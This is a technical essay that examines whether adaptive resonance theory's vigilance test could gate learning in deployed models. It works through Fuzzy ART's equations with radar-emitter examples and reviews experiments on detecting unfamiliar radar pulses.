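# Adaptive resonance theory's vigilance test as a rule for when a deployed model should learn and when it should freeze

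## Learning after deployment and the proposal to gate it

Adaptive resonance theory (ART) is a theory of how a brain, or a similarly built machine, can keep learning throughout its life without losing what it already knows. Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician and neuroscientist at Boston University, introduced it in 1976. An ART system sorts inputs into categories, each with a stored template. When an input arrives, the system picks a promising category and measures what fraction of the input its template accounts for. The vigilance test compares this fraction, the match score, with a threshold called vigilance (written ρ). If the score reaches the threshold, the system may learn the input as part of that category. Otherwise, it tries another category or opens a new one.

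Anyone who runs a deployed machine-learning model must similarly decide whether the model should learn from an unfamiliar input or leave its memory unchanged. A rule with a single adjustable threshold would be a convenient way to make that choice.

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, usually in many small steps, until the outputs are right often enough on example data. Deployment begins when people use the trained model on new inputs, and in most systems the weights stop changing then. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, describe a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own tasks) as a snapshot of the world at the time of its training, because its weights stay fixed once it is in use.

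A model that stops learning at deployment goes out of date. Sometimes the task stays the same while the data gradually change, and accuracy falls until someone retrains the model. Other changes are abrupt. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or situation than the training data. An ordinary classifier has no "none of the above" option, so it assigns such an input to one of its existing classes.

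Suppose a ship carries a receiver that picks up radar pulses and a classifier that identifies the type of transmitter, or emitter, from features such as carrier frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. Engineers trained the classifier on forty emitter types. A pulse train then arrives from a forty-first type, which is not in any library. The classifier still outputs one of the forty types it knows, perhaps with high confidence. Research benchmarks often leave out this problem. Bell and colleagues point out that many supply the identity of the task or make it irrelevant, whereas a system in real use must detect entirely new tasks and learn them as they arise.

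The natural remedy is to train the classifier on the new emitter, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data badly degrades performance on old data. The classifier uses the same weights for all forty existing emitters, so an update that improves its answer for the forty-first also changes weights the other forty depend on. If the old recordings are no longer in the training data, training will not correct the resulting errors. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally. Tasks arrive in sequence, and at each step the learner should keep its total expected error low across all tasks so far, although it has full data only for the current one.

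Large language models also lose abilities when they are trained further. In experiments that Hou and colleagues review, continued fine-tuning (further training on a narrower body of data) degraded domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension in models of one to seven billion parameters, and the larger models in that range lost more. Training on a sequence of new tasks also weakened instruction following and safety alignment, so the results of tests done before release may no longer apply. Part of the measured loss was recoverable because the underlying knowledge had survived, and keeping the lowest layers fixed largely prevented that part.

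Some operators have to keep updating their models regardless. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations kept entering production while old ones stayed in operation, and factories of this kind generate too much sensor data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Methods designed to learn in sequence without forgetting cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent relative to the baselines, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. This shows that the choice of learning method can matter a lot when a model has to keep learning, but it doesn't measure what a frozen model would have cost Bosch, because the baselines were mostly other ways of learning.

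### The stability-plasticity dilemma and the origin of ART

In 1980, Grossberg named the general difficulty the stability-plasticity dilemma. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (2019), by Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, defines plasticity as the ability of a learning algorithm to adapt and learn new patterns. Its definition of stability is narrower than the everyday one. It requires that a template never return to an earlier value once it has changed, and that an endless stream of inputs produce only a finite number of categories. A system that meets this definition cannot cycle forever, but it can still settle on wrong answers.

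Not every kind of learning needs stability. In *Adaptive resonance theory* (2013), Grossberg exempts the learning that calibrates movement, because an adult has no use for the motor settings that suited an infant's arm and benefits from overwriting them. The stability-plasticity dilemma applies to perception and cognition, where someone who learns a new face should not forget the old ones.

ART grew out of a defect that Grossberg found in competitive learning, the type of model he was working on in 1976. In these models, an input excites a set of category nodes, each through its own weights. The nodes inhibit one another until only one or a few stay active, and only the winners' weights move towards the input. Grossberg proved that learning stabilises if the inputs, or clusters of inputs, are few relative to the number of category nodes, but becomes unstable with arbitrary inputs. Such a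 model "could forget your parents' faces", he wrote in *Self-Organizing Neural Networks for Stable Control of Autonomous Behavior* (1993). A winning node learns each input it wins, regardless of what it represented before, so a run of new inputs can pull a category away from its old members. Those members may then fall into another category and pull it away from its own members.

One remedy is to reduce plasticity gradually until learning stops. Grossberg considered this only a partial remedy, useless for a recognition system that has to stay plastic through adulthood. The same objection applies to deployed models, since releasing a model with fixed weights effectively turns off its plasticity.

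ART instead makes the winner of the competition provisional. The winning category sends its template back down as an expectation, which the network compares with the input. If enough of the input matches, the two levels reinforce each other, which Grossberg calls resonance, and only then do the weights change. If too little matches, a separate orienting subsystem shuts the winner off before it can learn, and the search continues. If no existing category matches well enough, the network assigns the input to an unused node. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, argued that the categorising part of the network needs the orienting subsystem. Without it, that part would be either too rigid to form categories for unfamiliar patterns or so unstable that it constantly revised familiar ones.

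In 1987, Gail Carpenter and Grossberg published ART 1, an algorithm for binary inputs. In 1991, they and D. B. Rosen published Fuzzy ART, which also handles graded values.

### Fixed weights in 2026

Most operators of large models now handle the stability-plasticity dilemma by keeping the weights stable and seeking plasticity elsewhere. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes how this usually works for AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The model's weights are fixed at deployment and rarely, if ever, change afterwards. Each update would require training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety testing, and would risk catastrophic forgetting. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that builds memory systems for agents, leave the weights unchanged and store written lessons externally for the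 agent to use.

Hou and colleagues also find that learning across the field is spreading from the weights to the memories, skill libraries and interaction rules around a model. Developers commonly keep a deployed model's weights fixed, but they don't have to. They already revise deployed models in successive versions, and test-time training adjusts some of the weights, or some other writable state, while the model is in use. Bell and colleagues caution that careless adjustment can interfere with what the original training established and lead to catastrophic forgetting.

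There is also an administrative reason to leave a released model alone. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, red-team reviews (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) and, increasingly, an external sign-off, all of which refer to the exact numbers in its file. If those numbers change, the records no longer describe the model in use. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which sets out a method for letting a released model keep learning, calls this "loss of certification" and treats it as a tighter constraint than computing time.

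### Five responses to an unfamiliar input

In the ship example, suppose that the best-fitting category accounts for 60 percent of the new pulse train and that vigilance is set to 80 percent. The model has more options than simply learning or not learning.

| Response | Effect on what is stored | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Absorb | An existing category learns the input and changes to cover it | The template for a known coastal radar widens to take in the new pulses |
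| Create | A new category opens, and the old ones remain open to later learning | A forty-first type appears beside the forty, as yet without a name |
| Freeze | Nothing changes | The classifier reports the nearest of its forty types and stores nothing |
| Isolate | New components learn the input while the old ones stay fixed | An added module learns the new pulses, and the original weights stay as they were |
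| Abstain | The response concerns the output and leaves storage open | The classifier gives no name and passes the recording to an operator |

ART's basic loop uses only the top two rows, absorbing the input after a good match and creating a category after a bad one. Creating a category resembles isolation, since the rejected categories do not learn the input they failed to match. But those categories can still change on the next input, whereas isolation holds them fixed.

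Freezing a model's learning is easy to confuse with having it withhold an answer, and on a ship that confusion could be fatal. A frozen classifier can still label a missile-guidance radar as a fishing boat's navigation set, which leaves its memory unchanged but the crew unwarned. A classifier could also decline to name the emitter while a separate process learns from the recording. A gate on learning therefore does not determine what the system should output in the meantime.

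### The proposal in six premises

The proposal is to gate learning in a deployed model with ART's vigilance test. An input may update the model if its match score meets the threshold. If the score falls below the threshold, the operator confines any learning to new components or stops it.

The proposal is an analogy drawn from several literatures. The gate comes from ART, the isolated components come from continual learning, and the reason to freeze is the wish to keep a tested model as it was. Grossberg allows memories to change when an input comes close enough to an expectation, or when something completely new occurs, in which case the network learns in a new place. *Adaptive Resonance Theory* (Carpenter and Grossberg, 1993) describes novel inputs as triggering searches for better categories until the network has used up its memory capacity. Nothing in that account stops learning because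 an input looks odd. An operator who freezes the model at a low match is therefore doing the opposite of what ART does with novelty, and needs reasons from outside the theory.

For the whole argument to go through, six things have to be true.

1. A low match marks an unfamiliar input. The match score measures how much of an input a template covers, and this has to track novelty of the kind the operator cares about. A known emitter heard through heavy interference may match badly. A new emitter built to an old design may match well.

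2. An operator can set a threshold that reflects the cost of a wrong update. A number between 0 and 1 carries no information about losses by itself. Folding a hostile radar into a friendly category is far worse than opening a redundant category, and somebody has to translate that difference into a value of ρ.

3. Unfamiliarity is a reason to hold back learning. This is less secure than it sounds, because the unfamiliar input is often the one with most to teach. The classifier already handles the forty known types, and the forty-first is exactly what it lacks.

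4. Learning confined to new components leaves old behaviour intact. The old weights may stay exactly as they were while the system as a whole behaves differently. A newly created category competes for inputs, for example, and may win some that used to go to an old one.

5. The gate holds under drift and deception. Drift is gradual change in the inputs or in the right answers to them. A transmitter whose frequency creeps as its parts age may pass the test at every step, and so may an adversary who shifts a signal a little at a time until a friendly category covers a hostile radar.

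6. When the gate fires, not learning is the safe response. Freezing preserves behaviour that somebody has tested, but it preserves the errors too. If the new emitter becomes the commonest one in the area, a classifier that never learns it will be wrong most of the day.

These premises do not all support the same policy, and two of them are in tension. If learning in new components leaves old behaviour intact, then freezing protects little, and the operator could isolate every odd input and keep learning. Freezing is useful where new learning still alters old behaviour, or where the input itself may be an attack. An operator who only wants to know when to call a human needs a match score that detects novelty, a sensible threshold, and some assurance that neither drift nor an adversary can evade detection. That operator does not need to decide whether strange inputs are good or bad to learn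 from.

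## How the vigilance test sorts inputs

The vigilance test is easiest to follow in the Fuzzy ART version of the theory, because each category is a box that one can draw on paper. Brito da Silva and colleagues call Fuzzy ART arguably the most widely used ART model. Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen (1991) set out its equations in *Fuzzy ART*, and Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) still use them in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, a study of how attackers can fool a classifier built on Fuzzy ART.

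An input x is a list of d numbers, one for each feature, scaled between 0 and 1. Suppose the ship's receiver measures only carrier frequency and pulse length, so d = 2. A pulse train at (0.2, 0.3) has a fairly low frequency and fairly short pulses.

### Complement coding

Fuzzy ART first doubles the length of the input by appending how far each feature falls short of 1:

I = (x, 1 − x)

Complement coding, as Carpenter and colleagues call it, extends an input with one minus each of its values, so the pulse train (0.2, 0.3) becomes (0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7). A feature that is high in every member of a category keeps a large number in the first half of the category's template, and one that is low in every member keeps a large number in the second half. A feature that varies widely has small numbers in both halves, so it contributes little to later comparisons.

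Without the second half, templates shrink toward zero. Suppose the plain input (0.2, 0.3) opens a category, and then (0.1, 0.1) arrives. The template accounts for all of the new input, so the match is perfect, and the template drops to (0.1, 0.1), the part that the two inputs share. When (0.2, 0.3) returns, the template accounts for only 0.2 of the input's total of 0.5, a match score of 0.4. At any ordinary vigilance, the category rejects the input that created it. Carpenter and colleagues ran the same random sequence of two-feature inputs through both versions. With complement coding, eight categories came to cover every possible input. Without it, templates piled up near zero, where they matched almost nothing, and the system kept opening new ones.

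### One pass through the algorithm

Each category stores a template w of 2d numbers. The system also keeps a spare category, called uncommitted, that has learned nothing yet and whose template is all ones. *iCVI-ARTMAP* (2020) notes that a standard Fuzzy ART network always has one.

The symbol ∧ means taking the smaller number in each position of two lists, and vertical bars mean the sum of a list, so |(0.2, 0.3)| = 0.5. Each of the d features and its complement sum to 1, so |I| = d for every input.

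When an input arrives, the system ranks all categories by choice score:

choice score = |I ∧ w| / (α + |w|)

Here α, the choice parameter, is a positive constant that engineers usually set close to zero. The category with the highest score becomes the candidate. If several tie, the oldest becomes the candidate first.

The system then applies the vigilance test to the candidate:

match score = |I ∧ w| / |I| ≥ ρ

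If the candidate fails the test, the system resets it by setting its choice score to −1 for as long as the input lasts, and the category with the next-highest score becomes the candidate. The search continues until a category passes. If the uncommitted category passes, it becomes an ordinary category and the system adds a new uncommitted one.

The category that passes learns by this rule:

new w = β(I ∧ w) + (1 − β)w

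The learning rate β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1, which Carpenter and colleagues call fast learning, the template becomes I ∧ w in a single step. For an uncommitted category, I ∧ w is I, so its template becomes a copy of the input.

Fast learning would not work in most neural networks. Backpropagation, the standard training method, changes weights in proportion to the error on the current example. Carpenter and colleagues point out that removing the whole error at every step would make the network forget earlier examples indiscriminately. Fuzzy ART can take a full step because it changes only one template.

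For noisy data, they also suggest a compromise in which a new category copies its first input at once and then learns slowly. With a learning rate of β = 0.1, a category that opened on (0.2, 0.3) and then meets (0.3, 0.4) moves only a tenth of the way towards covering it. Ten repetitions of that input would move it about 65 percent of the way. The category therefore changes little after one freak reading but still adapts to a lasting change.

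Implementations differ over when a new category opens. In the 1991 equations, the uncommitted category competes on choice score like any other, with a score just under one half. The general algorithm in Brito da Silva and colleagues' survey opens a new category only after every existing one has failed the test. With a tiny α and ρ above 0.5, the results are identical because any category able to pass the test outranks the uncommitted one. At very low vigilance, they can differ. According to *Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART)*, the documentation for the current software library AdaptiveResonanceLib, ρ = 0 merges all inputs into a single category. That is true if a new category can open only after all existing ones fail. Under the 1991 rules, an input at (1, 1) would still open its own category after one at (0, 0), because the existing category's choice score for the new input is zero.

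### Four pulse trains

In this example, ρ = 0.8, β = 1 and α is close to zero. No categories exist when the first pulse train, (0.2, 0.3), arrives, so the network creates category 1 with the template (0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7).

The next input, (0.3, 0.4), becomes (0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6) after complement coding. Taking the smaller number in each position of this vector and category 1's template gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.6), which adds up to 1.8. Dividing by |I| = 2 gives a match score of 0.90, so category 1 accepts the input and those four numbers become its new template. The table shows category 1 through the whole sequence.

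| Input | Choice score | Match score | Outcome | Range of frequency and pulse length in category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | none | none | Opens category 1 | 0.2 and 0.3 exactly |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.90 | 0.90 | Category 1 absorbs it | 0.2 to 0.3, and 0.3 to 0.4 |
| (0.44, 0.44) | 0.90 | 0.81 | Category 1 absorbs it | 0.2 to 0.44, and 0.3 to 0.44 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.90 | 0.73 | Opens category 2 | No change |

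After the third input, category 1's template is (0.2, 0.3, 0.56, 0.56), so |w| = 1.62. Its overlap with (0.6, 0.4) is only 1.46, which gives the failing score of 0.73. At ρ = 0.7, category 1 would have accepted that input too, and all four pulse trains would be in one category.

### Why choice and match are separate

Category 1's choice score stays at 0.90 throughout the example, while its match score falls. The choice score divides the overlap by the current template's total, so it measures how much of that template would remain after learning this input. The match score divides the overlap by |I|, which is always 2, the same total that category 1's template had when it was new, so it measures how much of the original total would remain. A category can win the ranking repeatedly by stretching a little each time, and only the match score reflects the cumulative stretching. With α near zero,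 the match score is the product of the choice scores so far, so it falls from 0.90 to 0.81 (0.90 × 0.90) and then to 0.73.

Carpenter and colleagues describe the difference using fuzzy sets, in which membership comes in degrees. The choice score measures how far the template is a subset of the input, and the match score measures how far the input is a subset of the template.

Ranking categories by match score alone would change templates unnecessarily. Suppose (0.44, 0.44) arrives again after all four pulse trains. Category 1 already covers it and has a choice score of almost 1, against 0.90 for category 2. But category 2 has the higher match score, 0.90 against 0.81, because it is still a single point. Ranking by match score would assign the input to category 2 and expand that category into a region category 1 already covers. Ranking by choice score with a small α assigns the input to category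 1, whose template doesn't change. Carpenter and colleagues call α → 0 the conservative limit because it minimizes such changes.

Georgiopoulos, Dagher and colleagues (1999) examined the opposite extreme in *Properties of learning of a Fuzzy ART Variant*. When α is very large, choice scores rank existing categories in the same order as match scores do. The uncommitted category would then win every time, so they gave it enormous starting weights to prevent this. In their simulations, this variant clustered as well as ordinary Fuzzy ART, but its guarantee on training time is weaker. Ordinary Fuzzy ART with a small α settles after one pass through a list of inputs, while they could show only that the variant needs no more passes than the number of categories it has after the first pass. Separate choice and match scores are thus unnecessary for forming good clusters, but they lead to fewer changes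 to templates that already fit.

Separate choice and match scores also make the search useful. If a system ranks categories by match score and the top one fails, all the others must fail too. With separate scores, a lower-ranked category can still pass. Suppose a fifth pulse train arrives at (0.42, 0.50). Category 1 ranks first with a choice score of 0.96, because the input lies just outside its range, but its match score is 0.78 and it fails. Category 2 has a choice score of only 0.86, but its match score is also 0.86, so it passes and absorbs the input.

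### The limit on a box's size

The match score has a geometric meaning, which Carpenter and colleagues derive for fast learning. A category's template can be written as w = (u, 1 − v), where u and v both equal the first input when the category opens. For each later input x that the category learns, the rule compares w with (x, 1 − x) and keeps the smaller number in every position. In the first half, u therefore holds the lowest value of each feature so far. In the second half, keeping the smaller of 1 − v and 1 − x means keeping the larger of v and x, so v holds the highest. The points u and v are opposite corners of the smallest box that contains everything the category has learned.

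Adding up the template gives

|w| = Σuᵢ + Σ(1 − vᵢ) = d − Σ(vᵢ − uᵢ)

which is d minus the sum of the box's side lengths. Now, I ∧ w is the template the category would have after learning the input. If S is the sum of the side lengths of the box once it has stretched to reach the input, then |I ∧ w| = d − S. Dividing by |I| = d gives

match score = 1 − S/d

The match value is at least ρ exactly when S, the sum of the stretched box's sides, is at most d(1 − ρ), so the vigilance test limits the size of the box. In the example, the sides may add up to at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Category 1's sides are 0.24 and 0.14, which add up to 0.38, so the total can grow by only 0.02. Stretching the box to include (0.6, 0.4) would have brought the total to 0.54, which is over the limit.

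The limit applies only to the sum of the sides. With ten features and ρ = 0.8, the sides may total 2, so a box can span the full range of two features as long as its members match on the other eight. A category can therefore pass the test while covering every carrier frequency, even if carrier frequency is the feature that separates friend from foe.

Any input inside a box gets the same match score, because the box does not have to stretch. A second pulse train at (0.2, 0.3) would now score 0.81, although it is identical to the one that opened category 1. This makes no difference while ρ stays at 0.8, since a box within the size limit accepts every input inside it. But if the operator raised ρ to 0.85, the limit would drop to 0.3, and category 1 would fail the test for every input, including the three it learned from. Match tracking, which raises vigilance after a wrong prediction, uses the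 same effect to reject the category that made the mistake.

Boxes can grow but never shrink, because the learning rule cannot raise any number in a template. If a hostile radar's pulses stretch a friendly category's box, later friendly pulses cannot shrink it. Some other methods allow shrinking. Bayesian ART, which Brito da Silva and colleagues describe, represents each category as a bell-shaped distribution that can widen or narrow. Carpenter and colleagues note that an older box-based method, nested generalized exemplars, lets boxes both grow and shrink, and therefore loses Fuzzy ART's stability guarantees.

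### What the stability results promise

Carpenter and colleagues' main theorem applies to any sequence of inputs to a Fuzzy ART system with complement coding and fast learning. Each template's total can only fall, and each box settles at a size no larger than d(1 − ρ). Because a template's numbers can only decrease, it can never return to an earlier value after it changes, which meets one half of engineers' definition of stability.

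The theorem also guarantees that learning finishes in a single pass in the conservative limit, so showing the system a finite list of inputs a second time changes nothing. Each category's box contains every input the category has learned. When one of those inputs returns, a box that contains it has a choice score of practically 1, which is higher than the score of any box that excludes it. The winning box therefore already contains the input and is within the size limit, so it passes the test and does not change.

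The guarantee depends on a small α. Georgiopoulos and colleagues pointed out that nobody had proved that training ends for every value of α. Slow learning also weakens the guarantee. Carpenter and colleagues expect similar behaviour when existing categories learn slowly, but an input may have to be presented several times before the system settles.

The other half of the definition requires that an endless stream of inputs produce only finitely many categories. If the stream repeats a finite list, this follows from single-pass learning. If it keeps bringing new values, as it does for a deployed model, the number of categories may have no limit. In an artificial example with ρ = 0.8, the inputs (0, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.5) form a box 0.4 long with no height, which is the largest size allowed. The input (0, 0.51) would stretch that box to 0.41, so it has to open a new category, and (0.4, 0.51) then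 fills the new box in the same way. The same happens at any new height, however close to the last, so a stream of such pairs could go on opening categories forever. A real receiver's finite precision would eventually stop this, but possibly not before memory ran out.

In milder conditions, learning ends by itself. Carpenter and colleagues drew random inputs from a square at ρ = 0.4, and once eight boxes covered the square, no further input could change anything. Covering a space with more features takes far more boxes. With d features, a box whose sides average at most 1 − ρ has a volume of at most (1 − ρ)^d, so covering the whole space takes at least 1/(1 − ρ)^d boxes. At ρ = 0.8, that is 25 boxes for two features and almost ten million for ten. Real data usually occupy a small part of the space and need fewer boxes, but any input from outside the covered part will still cause learning.

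None of these results guarantees that an input will keep its category. After the fifth pulse train, category 2's box also covers (0.44, 0.44), an input that category 1 learned. Category 2's box is the smaller of the two, so the input now goes to category 2, even though category 1's template has not changed.

### The order of arrival

The same inputs can produce different categories when they arrive in a different order. If the four original pulse trains arrive in reverse order, still at ρ = 0.8, (0.6, 0.4) comes first and opens category 1. That category absorbs (0.44, 0.44) with a match score of 0.90, then (0.3, 0.4) with 0.83. It then rejects (0.2, 0.3), which scores 0.73 and opens category 2. There are again two categories, but (0.3, 0.4) and (0.44, 0.44) are now grouped with (0.6, 0.4), which was on its own before.

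Input order can also change the number of categories. At the same vigilance, the single-feature inputs 0, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 form two categories of two when presented in ascending order. If 0.15 and 0.30 come first, they share a category that cannot expand to include 0 or 0.45, so the system ends up with three categories.

Carpenter and Grossberg acknowledged in 1986 that what an ART network stores depends on its learning history as well as its starting state. Brito da Silva and colleagues still list this dependence on order among ART's open challenges. AdaptiveResonanceLib recommends shuffling the training data, which is sensible when all the data is available beforehand, but a ship detects emitters in whatever order it meets them. Two ships with the same software, settings and set of recordings could form different categories because they sailed different routes, so testing one ship's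 classifier would not show that the other's is reliable.

Several methods reduce the effect without removing it. *Towards Initialization-Agnostic Clustering with Iterative Adaptive Resonance Theory* (2025) lists some of them, including one that applies a visualisation technique to the data and another that monitors the quality of the clusters as they form. *Distributed dual vigilance fuzzy adaptive resonance theory learns online, retrieves arbitrarily-shaped clusters* (2019) presents a variant that learns one input at a time and is less sensitive to order.

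### An input always finds a category

An uncommitted category's template is all ones, so I ∧ w = I and its match score is 1. It therefore passes the vigilance test at every setting, including ρ = 1. In Georgiopoulos and colleagues' step-by-step version of the algorithm, an uncommitted candidate satisfies the criterion without any calculation. Vigilance determines which category learns an input, but it can't prevent learning, because an uncommitted category will accept any input that the existing categories reject.

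Higher vigilance protects existing categories from being stretched, but it also makes the system open more new ones. At ρ = 1 each distinct input gets its own category, which AdaptiveResonanceLib describes as memorisation. The name "vigilance" can therefore mislead an operator who expects trouble into raising the parameter to make the model more careful about what it learns.

In ordinary operation, ART's templates stay the same only when an input is familiar, meaning that it falls inside the winning category's box. The learning rule still applies, but it has nothing to change. Unfamiliar inputs add to the system unless they match no existing category and memory has no uncommitted category left for them.

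An operator who wants the system to freeze when a match is poor therefore has to modify it. The operator can cut off the supply of uncommitted categories, set the learning rate for existing categories to zero, or do both. Counting the unmodified version, this gives four different systems.

| | Uncommitted category available | No uncommitted category |
|---|---|---|
| Existing categories can learn | Ordinary ART: absorbs good matches and creates categories for poor ones | Absorbs good matches and freezes on poor ones |
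| Existing categories cannot learn | Isolates: stores poor matches as new categories and leaves old templates fixed | Freezes completely |

Without an uncommitted category, the search can end with no winner, and the 1991 equations do not cover that case. The operator would have to specify whether the classifier should then return the nearest emitter or no label.

Freezing only on poor matches, in the top right of the table, is also poorly suited to keeping a tested model unchanged, because good matches alter existing templates. A poor match that opens a new category leaves them as they were. In the worked example, this system would let category 1 grow from a single point to almost its maximum size. It would then not store (0.6, 0.4), the one later input that ordinary ART could have learned without changing category 1.

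## Whether a low match means an unfamiliar input

The proposal's first premise is that a low match marks an unfamiliar input. Carpenter, Grossberg and their colleagues faced this question in the late 1990s, on a problem much like the ship's. They wanted a classifier that would not label an aircraft or a radar if its type was missing from the training data. They considered using the match score to detect such inputs, found it inadequate, and based the classifier on a different number. They called it ARTMAP-FD, for "familiarity discrimination".

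### The familiarity score

ARTMAP-FD extends fuzzy ARTMAP, the supervised form of Fuzzy ART, in which every category also carries a class label and match tracking rejects a category that predicts the wrong one during training. Carpenter, Rubin and Streilein (1997), in *Threshold Determination for ARTMAP-FD Familiarity Discrimination*, kept this training procedure and changed only what the trained network does with a new input. The network picks the category with the highest choice score, as before, and then computes a familiarity score:

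familiarity score = |I ∧ w| / |w|

If the familiarity score is above a threshold γ, the network answers with that category's class. Otherwise it gives no answer. When α is close to zero, the familiarity score nearly equals the choice score, which an ordinary fuzzy ARTMAP network uses only to rank categories.

The box picture makes the difference from the match score easy to see. Let D be the distance from the input to the winning box, added up over the features. Stretching the box to reach the input lengthens its sides by D in total, so |I ∧ w| = |w| − D. The two scores are then

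familiarity score = 1 − D/|w|

match score = (|w| − D)/d

Every input inside the box has D = 0 and so a familiarity score of 1, but its match score falls as the box grows. A low match score can therefore come from a distant input or a large box. The table applies both formulas to category 1 from the worked example, which had |w| = 1.62 after three pulse trains, and to a new category consisting of a single point.

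| Input | Match score | Familiarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Inside category 1's box | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.03 outside category 1's box | 0.795 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 from a one-point category | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 from a one-point category | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An input inside category 1 gets a lower match score than an input 0.2 away from the single point the other category has learned. At ρ = 0.8, the vigilance test rejects an input 0.03 outside category 1 and accepts one 0.4 from the single point. As long as vigilance stays constant, a failed test shows that the input lies outside the winning box, but it may be only just outside. An operator who froze learning whenever the match fell below 0.8 would exclude an input close to a well-established category and let the model learn from a much less familiar one.

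Very high vigilance would mostly solve this problem, because when ρ is close to 1, every box stays tiny, |w| stays close to d, and the two scores nearly agree. But in the radar simulations of Carpenter and colleagues, vigilance identified unfamiliar targets accurately only when ρ was close to 1, and the network then created too many categories during training. The alternative was to train at ρ = 0, which keeps the number of categories low, and apply a threshold to the match score only afterwards. Boxes then grow to very different sizes, and the threshold may reject training inputs that lie inside the largest ones.

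An unfamiliar input can also get a high familiarity score. A pulse train at (0.43, 0.31) falls inside category 1's box and scores the maximum of 1.00, although it is at least 0.14 away from each of the three pulse trains that built the box. Training at ρ = 0 makes the empty regions inside boxes larger. Match tracking can keep a category from claiming inputs that belong to another known class, but it can't do this for a class nobody has recorded yet.

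### The radar experiments

*Familiarity Discrimination of Radar Pulses* (Granger, Grossberg and colleagues, 1998) tested ARTMAP-FD on 800 pulses that a Canadian defence laboratory had collected from twelve shipborne navigation radars. Each pulse was reduced to fifteen numbers. The network trained on three quarters of the pulses from nine radars. It then had to recognise the remaining quarter as familiar and all the pulses from the other three radars as unfamiliar. Granger and colleagues repeated this with four different choices of the three unfamiliar radars and averaged the results.

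The study measured the network's hit rate, which is the share of familiar inputs it accepts as familiar, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts as familiar. On the ship, a false alarm would be a new radar that the network fails to flag.

| Test | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real pulses, 12 navigation radars | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 9 simulated aircraft, one view each | 0.81 | 0.11 |
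| 36 simulated aircraft, one view each | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 36 simulated aircraft, 100 observations each | 0.99 | 0.06 |

On the real pulses, the network also named the right radar essentially every time it accepted a familiar pulse. A simpler method did about as well. It stores the training pulses and calls an input unfamiliar if the closest relevant one is too far away. Using only the nearest pulse, it accepted 13 or 14 percent of the unfamiliar pulses. Using the nearest 25, it matched ARTMAP-FD's 2 percent, with a hit rate of 0.92 or 0.93. But it had to keep 446 pulses in memory, while ARTMAP-FD needed the equivalent of 21. The good result therefore owes a lot to the data, in which different radars look different, and the advantage of ART was mainly that it used less memory.

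The simulated aircraft were harder to tell apart because they differed only in the position and length of their wings. The network's input was a range profile, a recording of how a radar pulse reflects from successive parts of the target. After training on 18 of the 36 aircraft, the network wrongly accepted about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones from a single view and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the familiar ones. Results improved greatly when it averaged familiarity over 100 observations, which took five seconds. Granger and colleagues reran the 100-observation test with the match score in place of the familiarity score, and the network separated familiar from unfamiliar aircraft less well.

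Five seconds is a short time to wait before identifying an aircraft, but a learning gate may have to act on each input as it arrives, as ART's does. Such a gate would have the single-view error rates unless the operator stored inputs and postponed the decision.

### Estimating the threshold during training

A sensible distance measure can still fail if its threshold is badly chosen. On the simulated aircraft, the nearest-neighbour method rejected every unfamiliar target, but only because its threshold was so strict that it also rejected 86 to 89 percent of the familiar ones.

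Carpenter and colleagues compared two ways of choosing γ. One is to leave several classes out of training, use them as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs, and pick the γ with the largest gap between hit rate and false alarm rate. Granger and colleagues used this method for the real pulses, then retrained the network on all the training data. The method requires a separate validation stage, so it does not suit a network that keeps learning in use.

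The other method uses scores collected during training. Before learning from each training input, the network records the familiarity score of the first category to win. If that category predicts the right class and absorbs the input, the score counts as an example of a familiar input's score. If it predicts the wrong class, match tracking resets it, and the score counts as an example of an unfamiliar input's score. The reasoning is that, relative to a category for class A, a nearby input from class B resembles an input from a class the network has never seen.

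For any γ, the share of the first group above γ estimates the hit rate, and the share of the second group above γ estimates the false alarm rate. Raising γ lowers both. The method picks the γ at which the network would reject familiar inputs as often as it would accept unfamiliar ones. Carpenter and colleagues improved the estimate by leaving out training inputs that already lay inside the winning box, because their perfect scores distorted the curves. They also gave more weight to events late in training, when the categories resemble those the network will use.

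For 36 aircraft and single views, this method predicted a hit rate of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.21. In testing, the rates were 0.77 and 0.24, almost the same as with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. The threshold also worked well for 100 observations, although the network had estimated it from single views. A network that keeps learning can update γ by storing past familiarity scores and giving older ones less weight.

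Two assumptions limit the method. The stand-ins must resemble the inputs that are actually unfamiliar. They did in the simulations, because the researchers had drawn the familiar and unfamiliar aircraft at random from one grid of wing shapes. The network must also receive a signal when its prediction is wrong. A receiver at sea seldom gets the correct label for a pulse, so there would be few reset events after deployment.

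### Distance in learned features

For the navigation radars, ARTMAP-FD's input was fifteen numbers that the researchers had chosen before training. A deep neural network instead computes its own features. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer sorts the result into classes. An engineer could draw ART boxes around those features or measure distance in some other way, but either approach can only detect differences that the features preserve.

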